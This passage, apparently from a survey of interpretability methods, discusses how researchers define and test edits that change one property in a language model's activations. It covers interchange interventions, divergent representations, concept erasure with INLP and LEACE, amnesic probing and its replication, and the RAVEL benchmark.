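Harding recommends this precaution for properties nobody has thought of, and LEACE applies the same idea to the average change over many vectors. But Harding asks only for the smallest distance "on some metric", and the choice of metric can determine what happens to Paris.

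Suppose the vector has two entries. The model reads the country from their sum, where −1 means France and +1 means Japan, and the continent from the second entry alone, where −1 means Europe and +1 means Asia. The vector for Paris is $(0, -1)$. By ordinary distance, the nearest vector with a sum of +1 is $(1, 0)$, which puts the continent halfway between Europe and Asia. But if the second entry normally varies only a third as much as the first, a researcher could reasonably count any change to it as three times as large. The nearest vector is then $(1.8, -0.8)$, where the continent is still fairly clearly Europe.

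So this definition doesn't settle in advance whether the continent, language or time zone changes. Each changes if the shortest path happens to run partly along its direction, however the property relates to the country. That is the definition's main weakness, but it doesn't require a list of other properties, which is an advantage.

### A value from another input

In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces part of the vector with the value it takes on another input, ideally one that differs in a single property, and leaves the rest alone. This doesn't require measuring distance. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at some location, and then adds $z$. If a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but inserts the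 contents of that location from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the outputs match the prediction for every pair of inputs, the location plays the role of the stored sum.

Here the proposed algorithm determines what should stay the same. The output keeps the 3 because the algorithm doesn't use $z$ to compute the stored sum. For Paris, swapping the country should leave the continent as Europe if the algorithm stores the two separately, but change it to Asia if the algorithm looks up the continent from the country. The definition allows either algorithm, and the experiment can help decide between them.

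Finding a suitable second input is harder for cities than for sums, because no real city differs from Paris only in its country. If the researcher inserts the whole vector for Tokyo, the model will treat the city as Tokyo. If the researcher inserts only part of Tokyo's vector, any other information in that part is inserted along with the country. The researcher could instead change one word in a sentence, from "Paris, a city in France" to "Paris, a city in Japan", but the model may treat the new sentence as fiction or as a mistake, and the vector would then differ in other ways too.

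Harding's objection, that the model may represent the other input wrongly, applies to cities too. If a model wrongly places Sapporo in Russia, using Sapporo as the source would make the model place Paris in Russia. The problem is worst when the researcher is trying to explain an error. In Harding's example about waltzes, the researcher wants to know whether the model would have judged the sentence grammatical if it had represented "waltzes" correctly, as a noun. Inserting a vector from another sentence shows what the model does in the state that sentence produced. This answers the question only if the model represented the noun correctly in that other sentence, which is the kind of thing the researcher was trying to establish.

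### Staying within the model's natural range

Even when both inputs are ordinary, a vector that combines parts of their vectors may be one the model never produces. A stricter definition therefore requires the edited vector to belong to the set $S_K$ of vectors that the model naturally produces for inputs with the target value $K$:

$$h' \in S_K$$

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an edited vector divergent when it falls outside this set.

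In ordinary text, a city in Japan is also in Asia, keeps Japanese time and has mostly Japanese-speaking residents. If the model's vectors reflect this, an edited vector that places Paris in Japan can stay within the natural range only if the continent, time zone and language change too. This makes the definition unsuitable for testing whether a model uses the country or the continent, because it rules out an edit that puts Paris in Japan but keeps it in Europe. The range also depends on which inputs the researcher counts, since a collection with enough alternate history might contain a Japanese city in Europe.

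Swapping entries between natural vectors can easily produce a vector outside the natural range. Suppose that the natural vectors for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. If a researcher combines the first entry of a vector at the right-hand edge with the second entry of a vector at the top, the result lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every vector that such swaps can produce. In a box, every value of one entry occurs with every value of the others, which isn't true of properties such as country and continent.

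They also measured divergence in language models from the Llama family, using three common kinds of edit. One added the average difference between two conditions, another replaced each vector with a reconstruction from a small number of learned directions, and the last swapped part of the vector after a learned rotation. For all three, the edited vectors were further from a natural sample than another natural sample was. Distance here is the average distance one set of vectors would have to move to become the other, so the result shows that divergence is common but doesn't give the proportion of edits that left the range.

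Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, if the next step multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$, adding any $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the result. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of an entry, a swap that preserves the sign doesn't change the output, even if it gives the entry a size that never occurs with the rest of the vector.

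Other departures make an experiment misleading. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is above zero:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

There are two natural vectors for class A and two for class B. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The table shows both class A vectors and one of the class B vectors:

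| Vector | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same class B vector after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit makes the network output A, but it works entirely through the third unit, which is inactive for every natural vector. The researcher would not have learned how the network normally recognises A.

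Moving the edited vector to the nearest mixture of the two class A vectors gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. The third unit is inactive again, but the sum is zero, so the network no longer classifies the vector as A. This vector is the midpoint between the two natural class A vectors, so an average of natural vectors can itself be unnatural.

Some harm may not show up in the experiment. Grant and colleagues added another layer that also receives a signal from the context. The edited vector still produced A when that signal was below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it produced a third class, C, which a signal of that size would never produce on its own. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts with a weak signal would consider it safe.

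To reduce divergence, the researchers trained the rotation with an added penalty on the distance between each edited vector and the average of natural vectors that have the intended values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate. In a small artificial task, rotations that produced less divergence also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on. But the penalty requires natural examples of the intended combination. The original dataset for the language-model experiment contained few, so the researchers had to generate suitable inputs. For some combinations, such as a city in both Japan and Europe, there may be no natural examples.

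### The same answers to other questions

A researcher can also ignore the vector and look at what the model says about Paris. On this definition, an edit leaves everything else unchanged if, for every question $q$ about another property, the model's answer $A$ is the same before and after:

$$A(q, h') = A(q, h)$$

Researchers who change the facts stored in a model's weights use similar tests. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard check called specificity, which tests whether facts unrelated to the edit survive it. CounterFact, a benchmark with such a check, includes edits such as changing the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. RAVEL, a benchmark for edits to activation vectors, also scores whether answers about other properties stay the same.

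In the Paris example, only the country should change. The model's answers should put the city in Japan but still in Europe, with French-speaking residents and Central European Time. This is easy to test, and it avoids Harding's worry that a probe may decode the vector differently from the model, because the model's own later layers do the decoding.

Its main weakness is that it counts some correct edits as failures. Suppose the later layers work out a city's continent from its country. An edit that changes only the country at the chosen layer will then also change the model's answer about the continent, because the later layers use the new country. A probe for the continent at the edited layer might show no change. Woodward's conditions exempt such downstream changes.

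Comparing only the model's answers can also miss real changes, as can comparing only a probe's accuracy. The model may still answer "Europe" when that answer has become far less probable, and a differently worded question might then produce a different answer. Comparing probabilities as well as answers helps, but no list of questions covers every other property.

### Holding fixed only what does not follow

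Under the remaining definition, the consequences of the edit may change, but everything else must stay the same. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for facts, which they write as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, country, France). An edit $\delta$ replaces one object with another, and its ripple effect $R(\delta)$ is the set of further facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the new state of the world. A good edit makes the changes in $R(\delta)$ and keeps the rest of $K$, the set of facts the model holds.

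They write that moving Rome from Italy to France, an edit almost identical to the Paris one, also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome, among much else. By the same reasoning, if Paris is moved to Japan, it should be in Asia and on Japanese time, its residents should speak Japanese, and the Eiffel Tower should be in Japan.

Some of these consequences are more certain than others. If Paris lies within Japan's present borders, it is certainly in Asia and on Japanese time, because all of Japan is. The language is less certain, because the two million Parisians would still know French, and people in many cities speak a language that is not their country's main one. If Japan has instead acquired Paris in its current location, the city is still in Europe and its time zone depends on legislation. The definition's main weakness is that somebody has to decide what follows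 from an edit, and for one as odd as this there may be no right answer.

Cohen and colleagues limit the problem by testing only facts within two steps of the edit. Some of their tests check that related facts change when they should. For example, if an edit moves a city to another country, the model should place the city on that country's continent. Other tests check that the edit leaves certain facts alone. If an edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, the model should still name the siblings he already had and the same mother.

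They used about 5,000 edits to test three methods for changing a model's weights on five language models. The methods could change the chosen fact but often failed to change the facts that followed from it. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods but still left many errors. Neither approach edited an activation vector directly, so the results don't show how well consequences would follow from such an edit.

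"Ripple effect" has nearly opposite meanings in this research. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects* uses it for changes that ought to happen, while *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it mainly for unwanted side effects and traces them to correlations between facts in the model's internal space. *ChainEdit* (2025), a later method for spreading an edit to the facts that follow from it, distinguishes beneficial ripple effects from harmful ones. A change from Europe to Asia could be of either kind. The model may have inferred the new continent from the new country, or the edit may have overwritten the continent directly because the directions for country and continent overlap. The model answers "Asia" in both cases, but a probe for the continent can help to tell them apart. If the probe still indicates Europe just after the edit and Asia only some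 layers later, the model probably inferred the change.

A researcher can draw the dependencies between properties of texts as a causal graph, with an arrow from each property to those it influences. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) uses such a graph to choose which concept's effect to measure (the treated concept) and which concepts to preserve (the control concepts). Its running example is a classifier that judges whether a news article is positive or negative. The classifier may give an article about Donald Trump a negative score because of his name or because of adjectives such as "petty" and "vindictive", which tend to occur with his name.

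Rewriting the article about a different politician while keeping everything else the same would be very hard. Feder and colleagues instead train a second copy of BERT to remove information about the treated concept and keep information about the controls. They then compare the classifier's predictions from the two versions to estimate the concept's effect. To check the estimate, they built datasets that include hand-made pairs of texts differing in a single concept, and compared it with the true effect found from those pairs. Harding notes that their method addresses a related but different problem, because it retrains the model instead of editing its vectors. But both approaches involve the same choice of what to preserve.

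That choice affects what the experiment measures. Feder and colleagues point out that Trump's presence in a text influences its adjectives. The result includes any effect the name has through the adjectives only if the researcher lets them change with it. Measuring the effect with or without that part is sensible. For Paris, an arrow from country to continent means that the continent may change with the country, and without the arrow it should stay the same. The graph comes from the researcher's view of the world, and the model's own computation may not have the same arrows.

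### Why a change of coordinates does not settle the question

It may seem that all this could be avoided by finding better coordinates. If some transformation of the vector gave one coordinate for the country, another for the continent and so on, the researcher could change the country's coordinate and keep the others fixed. Formally, the researcher looks for an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, and makes the edit

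$$h' = \phi^{-1}(z_1', z_2, \dots, z_d), \qquad (z_1, \dots, z_d) = \phi(h)$$

where $z_1$ is the coordinate for the country and $z_1'$ is its new value.

But more than one set of coordinates would work. We could use the country and the continent, or the country and whether the continent is the usual one for that country. Paris is "France, Europe" in the first pair and "France, yes" in the second. Each pair can be computed from the other. If we change France to Japan and keep the other coordinate fixed, the first pair gives a city in Europe and the second gives a city in Asia.

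The model's behaviour might still show which coordinates it uses. In a common method, distributed alignment search, a researcher proposes an algorithm and trains an alignment map, usually a rotation, so that swapping coordinates between inputs changes the model's output as the algorithm predicts. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

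1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always have different vectors.
3. At every layer, some vector exists that would produce any given output.
4. The network has room to compute the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct outputs for the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be made to match the network perfectly on swaps between inputs by choosing a suitable alignment map. Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Every input has its own vector, so the map can assign each vector the coordinates the algorithm requires. A swap then produces new coordinates, which the map can send back to any vector that leads to the predicted output. An algorithm that stores the continent separately and one that looks it up from the country would therefore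 both match the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm stores whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and uses this to pick the name. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia language models with random weights. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, they reached more than 80% on an untrained network. Rotations came close to a perfect score on the sentence task only when the language model was fully trained.

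The maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training, so a map that works on new material is better evidence than one that only fits its training data. In the equality task, accuracy also stayed at about 50% with every kind of map for one proposed algorithm that stores the first input unchanged. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, since the network seemed to contain the information.

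One remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a variable with a causal role non-linearly. But a linear map will miss anything a model does store non-linearly, and researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The title of the paper by Sutter, Minder and colleagues refers to this dilemma.

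Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding to a language model one neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The vector for "The man next to the counter" is $(-1, -0.5)$, where the first entry is the new neuron and a negative second entry makes the verb singular. The same sentence with "woman" gives $(1, -0.5)$. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the second vector into the first gives $(0, 0.5)$. The second entry is now positive, so the model continues with "are". The model appears to use gender to choose the verb, even though the neuron cannot affect its output. The researchers found similar combinations of used and unused features with trained linear maps, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

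Even swapping plain neurons, without any learned map, may not single out one account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tried every possible set of neurons. Two different algorithms each matched the network perfectly in several places.

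### Which definition suits which question

No choice of coordinates can therefore replace a decision about what the edit should leave alone. That decision depends on what the researcher wants to find out:

| Definition | Continent, language and time zone of Paris | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The edited vector is as close as possible to the original | No fixed verdict; depends on the directions and on the measure of distance | How small a change is enough to alter the model's answer about the country? |
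| The changed part takes its value from another input | Depends on what the swapped part carries and how later layers use it | Does this part of the model do what a proposed algorithm says it does? |
| The edited vector stays within the natural range | All change | How does the model process the states it normally has? |
| Answers about other properties stay the same | All stay | Can a developer change one answer without affecting the rest? |
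| Only what does not follow from the edit stays fixed | Continent and time zone change if the city has moved; language probably changes too | Does the model draw the right consequences from a new fact? |

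## Experiments that erase one property

The early experiments tested whether a language model uses a property by erasing it with iterative null-space projection (INLP). Much of the later work is about how much else this method removes.

### Iterative null-space projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove information such as gender from vectors. Each round trains a linear probe with weight matrix $W$ to predict the property from the current vectors, then projects those vectors onto the null space of $W$, the set of vectors $x$ with $Wx = 0$. The rounds continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

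The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry some information about the property being erased. Take the earlier vector $(Z, Y)$, whose two properties agree on 90% of inputs. A probe for $Z$ that separates the labels by the widest margin uses only the first entry, so projecting out its direction gives $(0, Y)$. A new probe can then predict $Z$ from $Y$ with 90% accuracy, and projecting out its direction leaves $(0, 0)$. LEACE would leave an entry that still has a correlation of 0.6 with $Y$.

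Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of erasure on the vectors of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%.

Harding cites this result in the first of two criticisms of INLP. Later layers might decode a property non-linearly, so an edit that defeats only linear probes may not reduce the information available to those layers. Her second criticism is that INLP does nothing to protect other properties and removes more than is needed to test whether a model uses a property. She still thinks INLP can provide coarse evidence about what a model uses.

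### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied INLP to BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. They erased one property at a time from the final layer's vector for a word, then had BERT's output layer predict the word from the edited vector. The six properties were the word's dependency label (its grammatical relation to the word it depends on), its fine and coarse part of speech, its named-entity type, whether a phrase starts there, and whether one ends there. The main version left the word in BERT's input, so without an edit BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time.

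The experiment included two controls. One removed the same number of directions, chosen at random, to check whether any edit of that size would do as much harm. The other attached 32 numbers representing the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing that one property was enough to explain the damage.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after removing random directions | Accuracy after returning the labels |
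|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses the first four properties to predict words but does not use phrase boundaries at this layer, even though probes detected those boundaries with 83–85% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed word prediction.

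The evidence on dependency labels is weak. INLP removed nearly the whole vector, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. In a second version of the experiment, which hid the word from BERT, INLP removed every dimension, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of dependency labels. Accuracy was 4.7% after both the targeted and the random removal.

BERT's errors are more informative. When the word was hidden, erasing the coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Removing random directions had almost no effect on accuracy for determiners. After the erasure, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "final" instead of "a". A model without part-of-speech information would make errors like these, so the output degraded in the expected way, as Harding requires.

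Neither control tests for damage to any particular other property. Even with the random control, the removed directions may have carried some other useful property. When the labels are returned, the retrained output layer can learn to make up for unrelated damage, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. The labels also bring back information about correlated properties. A word whose dependency label is "determiner" is almost certainly a determiner, so returning dependency labels restores much of what the edit may have removed about parts of speech.

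Later layers recovered much of what an early erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the word visible to the model, probes on later layers were only about 6–13 percentage points less accurate than without the erasure. When they erased it from layers in the second half of the network, the drop was 17–46 points.

### The 2025 re-run

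Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for dependency labels and both part-of-speech classifications, but could not obtain the data for the other three properties. They compared INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, a method from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). For each label, mean projection takes the difference between the average vector for that label and the average of all the other vectors, then projects out all these differences at once. In the 2022 experiments on gender, a single projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

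The table gives BERT's accuracy in the re-run, with the word visible:

| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

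INLP's result for the fine part of speech did not replicate. The number of rounds INLP needs depends partly on chance, and in the replication it removed 765 directions instead of 585. Removing 765 random directions did more harm than removing the ones INLP chose, so by the rules of amnesic probing the INLP experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The comparison with random removal also reversed for dependency labels, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count that result as reproduced because every version left BERT almost useless. The result for the coarse part of speech replicated.

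The more precise methods support the original claim that BERT uses all three properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, which reduced linear probes to roughly the level of guessing, and in every case this lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did. But the effects were far smaller: erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original experiment, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the original drop therefore probably came from removing other information along with the labels. Alternatively, INLP may also have removed non-linear information about the labels that the other methods left in place.

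The property whose erasure caused the largest loss also changed, from dependency labels in the original experiment to the fine part of speech with LEACE, where the loss was 23 points. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because INLP removed a different share of the vector for each.

Returning the labels after LEACE or mean projection restored accuracy to about 97% for all three properties, compared with 87% for dependency labels after INLP. This is consistent with LEACE and mean projection removing less information beyond the target property than INLP does. However, returning dependency labels still restores information about parts of speech, whichever method removed it.

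### Probes that rely on correlated properties

Mean projection and LEACE use averages and covariances instead of INLP's trained probes. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a trained probe for $Z$ may rely on features of a correlated property $Y$ even when the features of $Z$ alone are enough for perfect accuracy.

The reason is that training favours a wide margin, which is the distance from the probe's decision boundary to the nearest training vectors. Suppose the first entry of a vector encodes $Z$ and the second encodes $Y$. When $Z$ is positive, the vectors are $(1, 1)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and when $Z$ is negative, both signs are reversed. The sign of the first entry always gives $Z$, with a margin of 1, and so does the sign of the two entries' sum, with a margin of 1.41. A probe trained to maximise the margin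 therefore uses the sum.

INLP then projects out the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Suppose a fixed classifier for $Y$ reads only the sign of the second entry:

| Vector before the edit | Vector after the edit | Reading of $Y$ before | Reading of $Y$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| (3, −1) | (2, −2) | −1 | −2 |

Before the edit, this classifier ignored $Z$. Its reading is now half the original second entry minus half the original first entry, so it depends on $Z$ and has the wrong sign for $(3, 1)$. A new probe can still predict $Z$ from most of the edited vectors, so INLP runs another round, which reduces every vector to $(0, 0)$.

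To test this on text, Kumar, Tan and Sharma trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of $Z$, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Erasing $Z$ should then have left their accuracy unchanged. The researchers varied how often the labels for $Y$ and $Z$ agreed in the data they gave INLP, from 50% (no correlation) upward:

- In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and $Z$ was the length of the sentence. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every level of correlation. It fell sooner when the correlation was stronger.
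- In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task was to detect contradictions and $Z$ was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever the labels were correlated.
- In two collections of tweets, the tasks were to detect mentions of other users and to judge sentiment, and $Z$ was the author's gender or race. With correlated labels, accuracy fell below 60%.

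Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. In the artificial dataset with 80% agreement, the classifier's accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing the length of a sentence shifted its predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before any erasure.

In amnesic probing, the lost accuracy would count as evidence that these classifiers used $Z$, even though they did not. The random-direction control might not prevent this mistake, because removing a few random directions would seldom remove the features of $Y$. Returning the labels of $Z$ would be a better safeguard. If INLP had destroyed every feature of $Y$, and $Z$ agreed with $Y$ on 80% of examples, the returned labels could restore accuracy only to 80%.

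### Completeness against selectivity

Canby and colleagues object that the evidence against erasure came only from linear methods that remove a property. They compared two such methods with four that replace one value of a property with another. They used the BERT experiment on "the boy with the keys", which aims to change the subject's number without changing the other noun's.

Besides selectivity, they score completeness, which is how close the edit brings a validation probe's prediction for the target, $p$, to the ideal prediction, $p^*$:

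$$\mathrm{Com} = 1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, p^*) \quad\text{(replacement)}, \qquad \mathrm{Com} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, p^*) \quad\text{(removal)}$$

For a replacement, $p^*$ gives the new value probability 1. For a removal, it gives all $k$ labels equal probability, and the factor $k/(k-1)$ scales the score to run from 0 to 1. If the probe still gives "singular" probability 0.8 after a removal, the distance from an even split is 0.3, so the completeness is 0.4.

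They call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability:

$$\mathrm{Rel} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Com} \cdot \mathrm{Sel}}{\mathrm{Com} + \mathrm{Sel}}$$

An edit with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.2 has a reliability of 0.33, whereas the ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.6.

Each method has a setting that controls its strength. The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer at each method's most reliable setting:

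| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes what successive linear probes read | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a subspace chosen to defeat the best linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Pushes the vector to the other side of INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Takes one gradient step against a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
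| PGD | Takes many smaller gradient steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Combines several attacks on a non-linear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Stronger settings generally made the edits more complete but less selective, and no method scored well on both measures in every layer. The three methods that used non-linear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in almost every layer.

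INLP's low completeness may partly reflect the difficulty of scoring removals, so its selectivity is more informative. Even at its best setting, where it removed only eight directions, INLP changed the prediction for the other noun by an average of 22% of the largest possible change. This is direct evidence of damage to a specific property, which the controls in amnesic probing could not provide. However, the two properties are unusually similar because both concern the number of a noun. An edit to one might do less harm to a different kind of property, such as the sentence's tense.

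The scores also depend on the choice of validation probe. With linear validation probes instead of non-linear ones, INLP and RLACE had higher completeness but lower selectivity.

### Leakage, interference, retention and purity

A linear erasure divides the vector into a part that it removes and a part that it leaves. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, train new probes on both parts, which gives four measures:

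| | Part removed | Part left |
|---|---|---|
| **Target property** | Retention: the probe's accuracy, ideally high | Leakage: the probe's accuracy, ideally low |
| **Another property** | Purity: the probe's error rate, ideally high | Interference: the probe's error rate, ideally low |

Canby and colleagues keep their validation probes fixed, so selectivity measures whether an existing probe gives the same result after the edit as before. Naowarat and colleagues instead train their probes after the edit, so interference measures whether a new probe can still recover the information. The later layers of a language model also stay fixed during an experiment, so an edit with low interference may still disturb them.

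Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to find the part to remove, to train the probes and to test them. They compared five ways of finding that part, first on BERT's vectors for short biographies with labels for two genders and 28 professions. Before any erasure, probes had an error rate of 0.9% for gender and 25.3% for profession. Always guessing the most common label would be right 53.5% of the time for gender and 30.0% for profession. The table compares LEACE with simply removing the directions that one linear probe reads:

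| Erased property | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | One linear probe | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Profession | One linear probe | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |

Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error rate for profession by only 1.2 percentage points, but erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A researcher who tried only the first edit would have concluded that the two properties were almost separate. Naowarat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to gender taking up one direction here, while the 28 professions take up many more, some of which overlap with gender.

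Removing the directions of one linear probe caused almost no interference, but it erased neither property. A new probe could still identify gender 98.7% of the time afterward. Low interference is therefore meaningful only if leakage is also low, just as selectivity is meaningful only if the erasure is also complete.

The linear probe and LEACE picked out different parts of the vector, yet according to the retention scores, gender was 99.3% predictable from either part. BERT encodes gender redundantly, so a direction that predicts gender well may not be the only one that matters.

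Naowarat and colleagues also tested HuBERT, a speech model whose vectors carry information about both the sound being spoken and the speaker. Erasing either property with LEACE raised the error rate for the other by about one percentage point or less. But LEACE's guarantee that no linear probe can recover the erased property holds only for the data used to compute the edit. When the researchers computed the edit from one group of 40 speakers and tested it on another, a probe could still identify the speaker 54.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing.

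They then computed the edit from 1,172 speakers and removed more and more dimensions:

| Dimensions removed, of 768 | Leakage: accuracy for the speaker | Interference: error rate for the sound |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 200 | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Before any edit, the error rate for sounds was 12.2%. At first, more of the information about the speaker could be erased with almost no loss of information about sounds. Removing the last traces of the speaker caused a much larger loss.

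### What the damage depends on

Erasing one property usually damages others, but across these experiments the damage ranges from about one percentage point to the loss of everything a classifier needs. Much of the difference comes from how many directions the edit removes, which explains why INLP looked destructive in BERT and LEACE did far less harm. Correlation between the properties also matters. The proof about covariance showed that completely erasing one property always affects the properties correlated with it.

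Non-linear methods face the same trade-off. Simai and colleagues train their eraser several times with different weights on independence from the target, to measure how much accuracy on another task is lost at each level of erasure. Some non-linear methods are also hard to use for testing a language model. According to *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), Obliviator may change the vectors' length, in which case the model's later layers could not process them.

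Avitan and colleagues' method is meant to protect even properties nobody has listed, by keeping each edit close to the vectors the model naturally produces. It takes small gradient steps against a non-linear probe for the target property. Before each step, it finds the nearest unedited vectors, estimates the directions in which they vary most, and discards the part of the step outside those directions. It also limits the step's length to a fraction of the average distance to those vectors.

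The tests of the method covered 119 settings, including three properties in each of 13 language models. For a given amount of leakage, the constrained steps did less damage to the properties checked than steps that could go in any direction. Staying close to natural vectors probably protects properties less when they correlate with the target, as in the Paris example.

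## Experiments that replace or steer one property

Replacing a property's value with another lets researchers predict the model's output more precisely than erasing the property does. If an edit changes only the continent encoded in the vector for Paris, from Europe to Asia, the model should answer "Asia" when asked for the continent and still answer "French" when asked for the language.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

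Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark from predictions of this kind. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. They tested Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, on entities and prompts for which it nearly always answered correctly (97% of the time for cities). This selection largely addresses Harding's worry that a model may misrepresent the input that supplies the replacement.

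To change the continent of Paris, a researcher first runs the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and stores the residual-stream vector at the last token of "Tokyo". The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces part of the vector at the last token of "Paris":

$$h(x) \;\mapsto\; (I - W^\top W)\,h(x) + W^\top W\,h(x')$$

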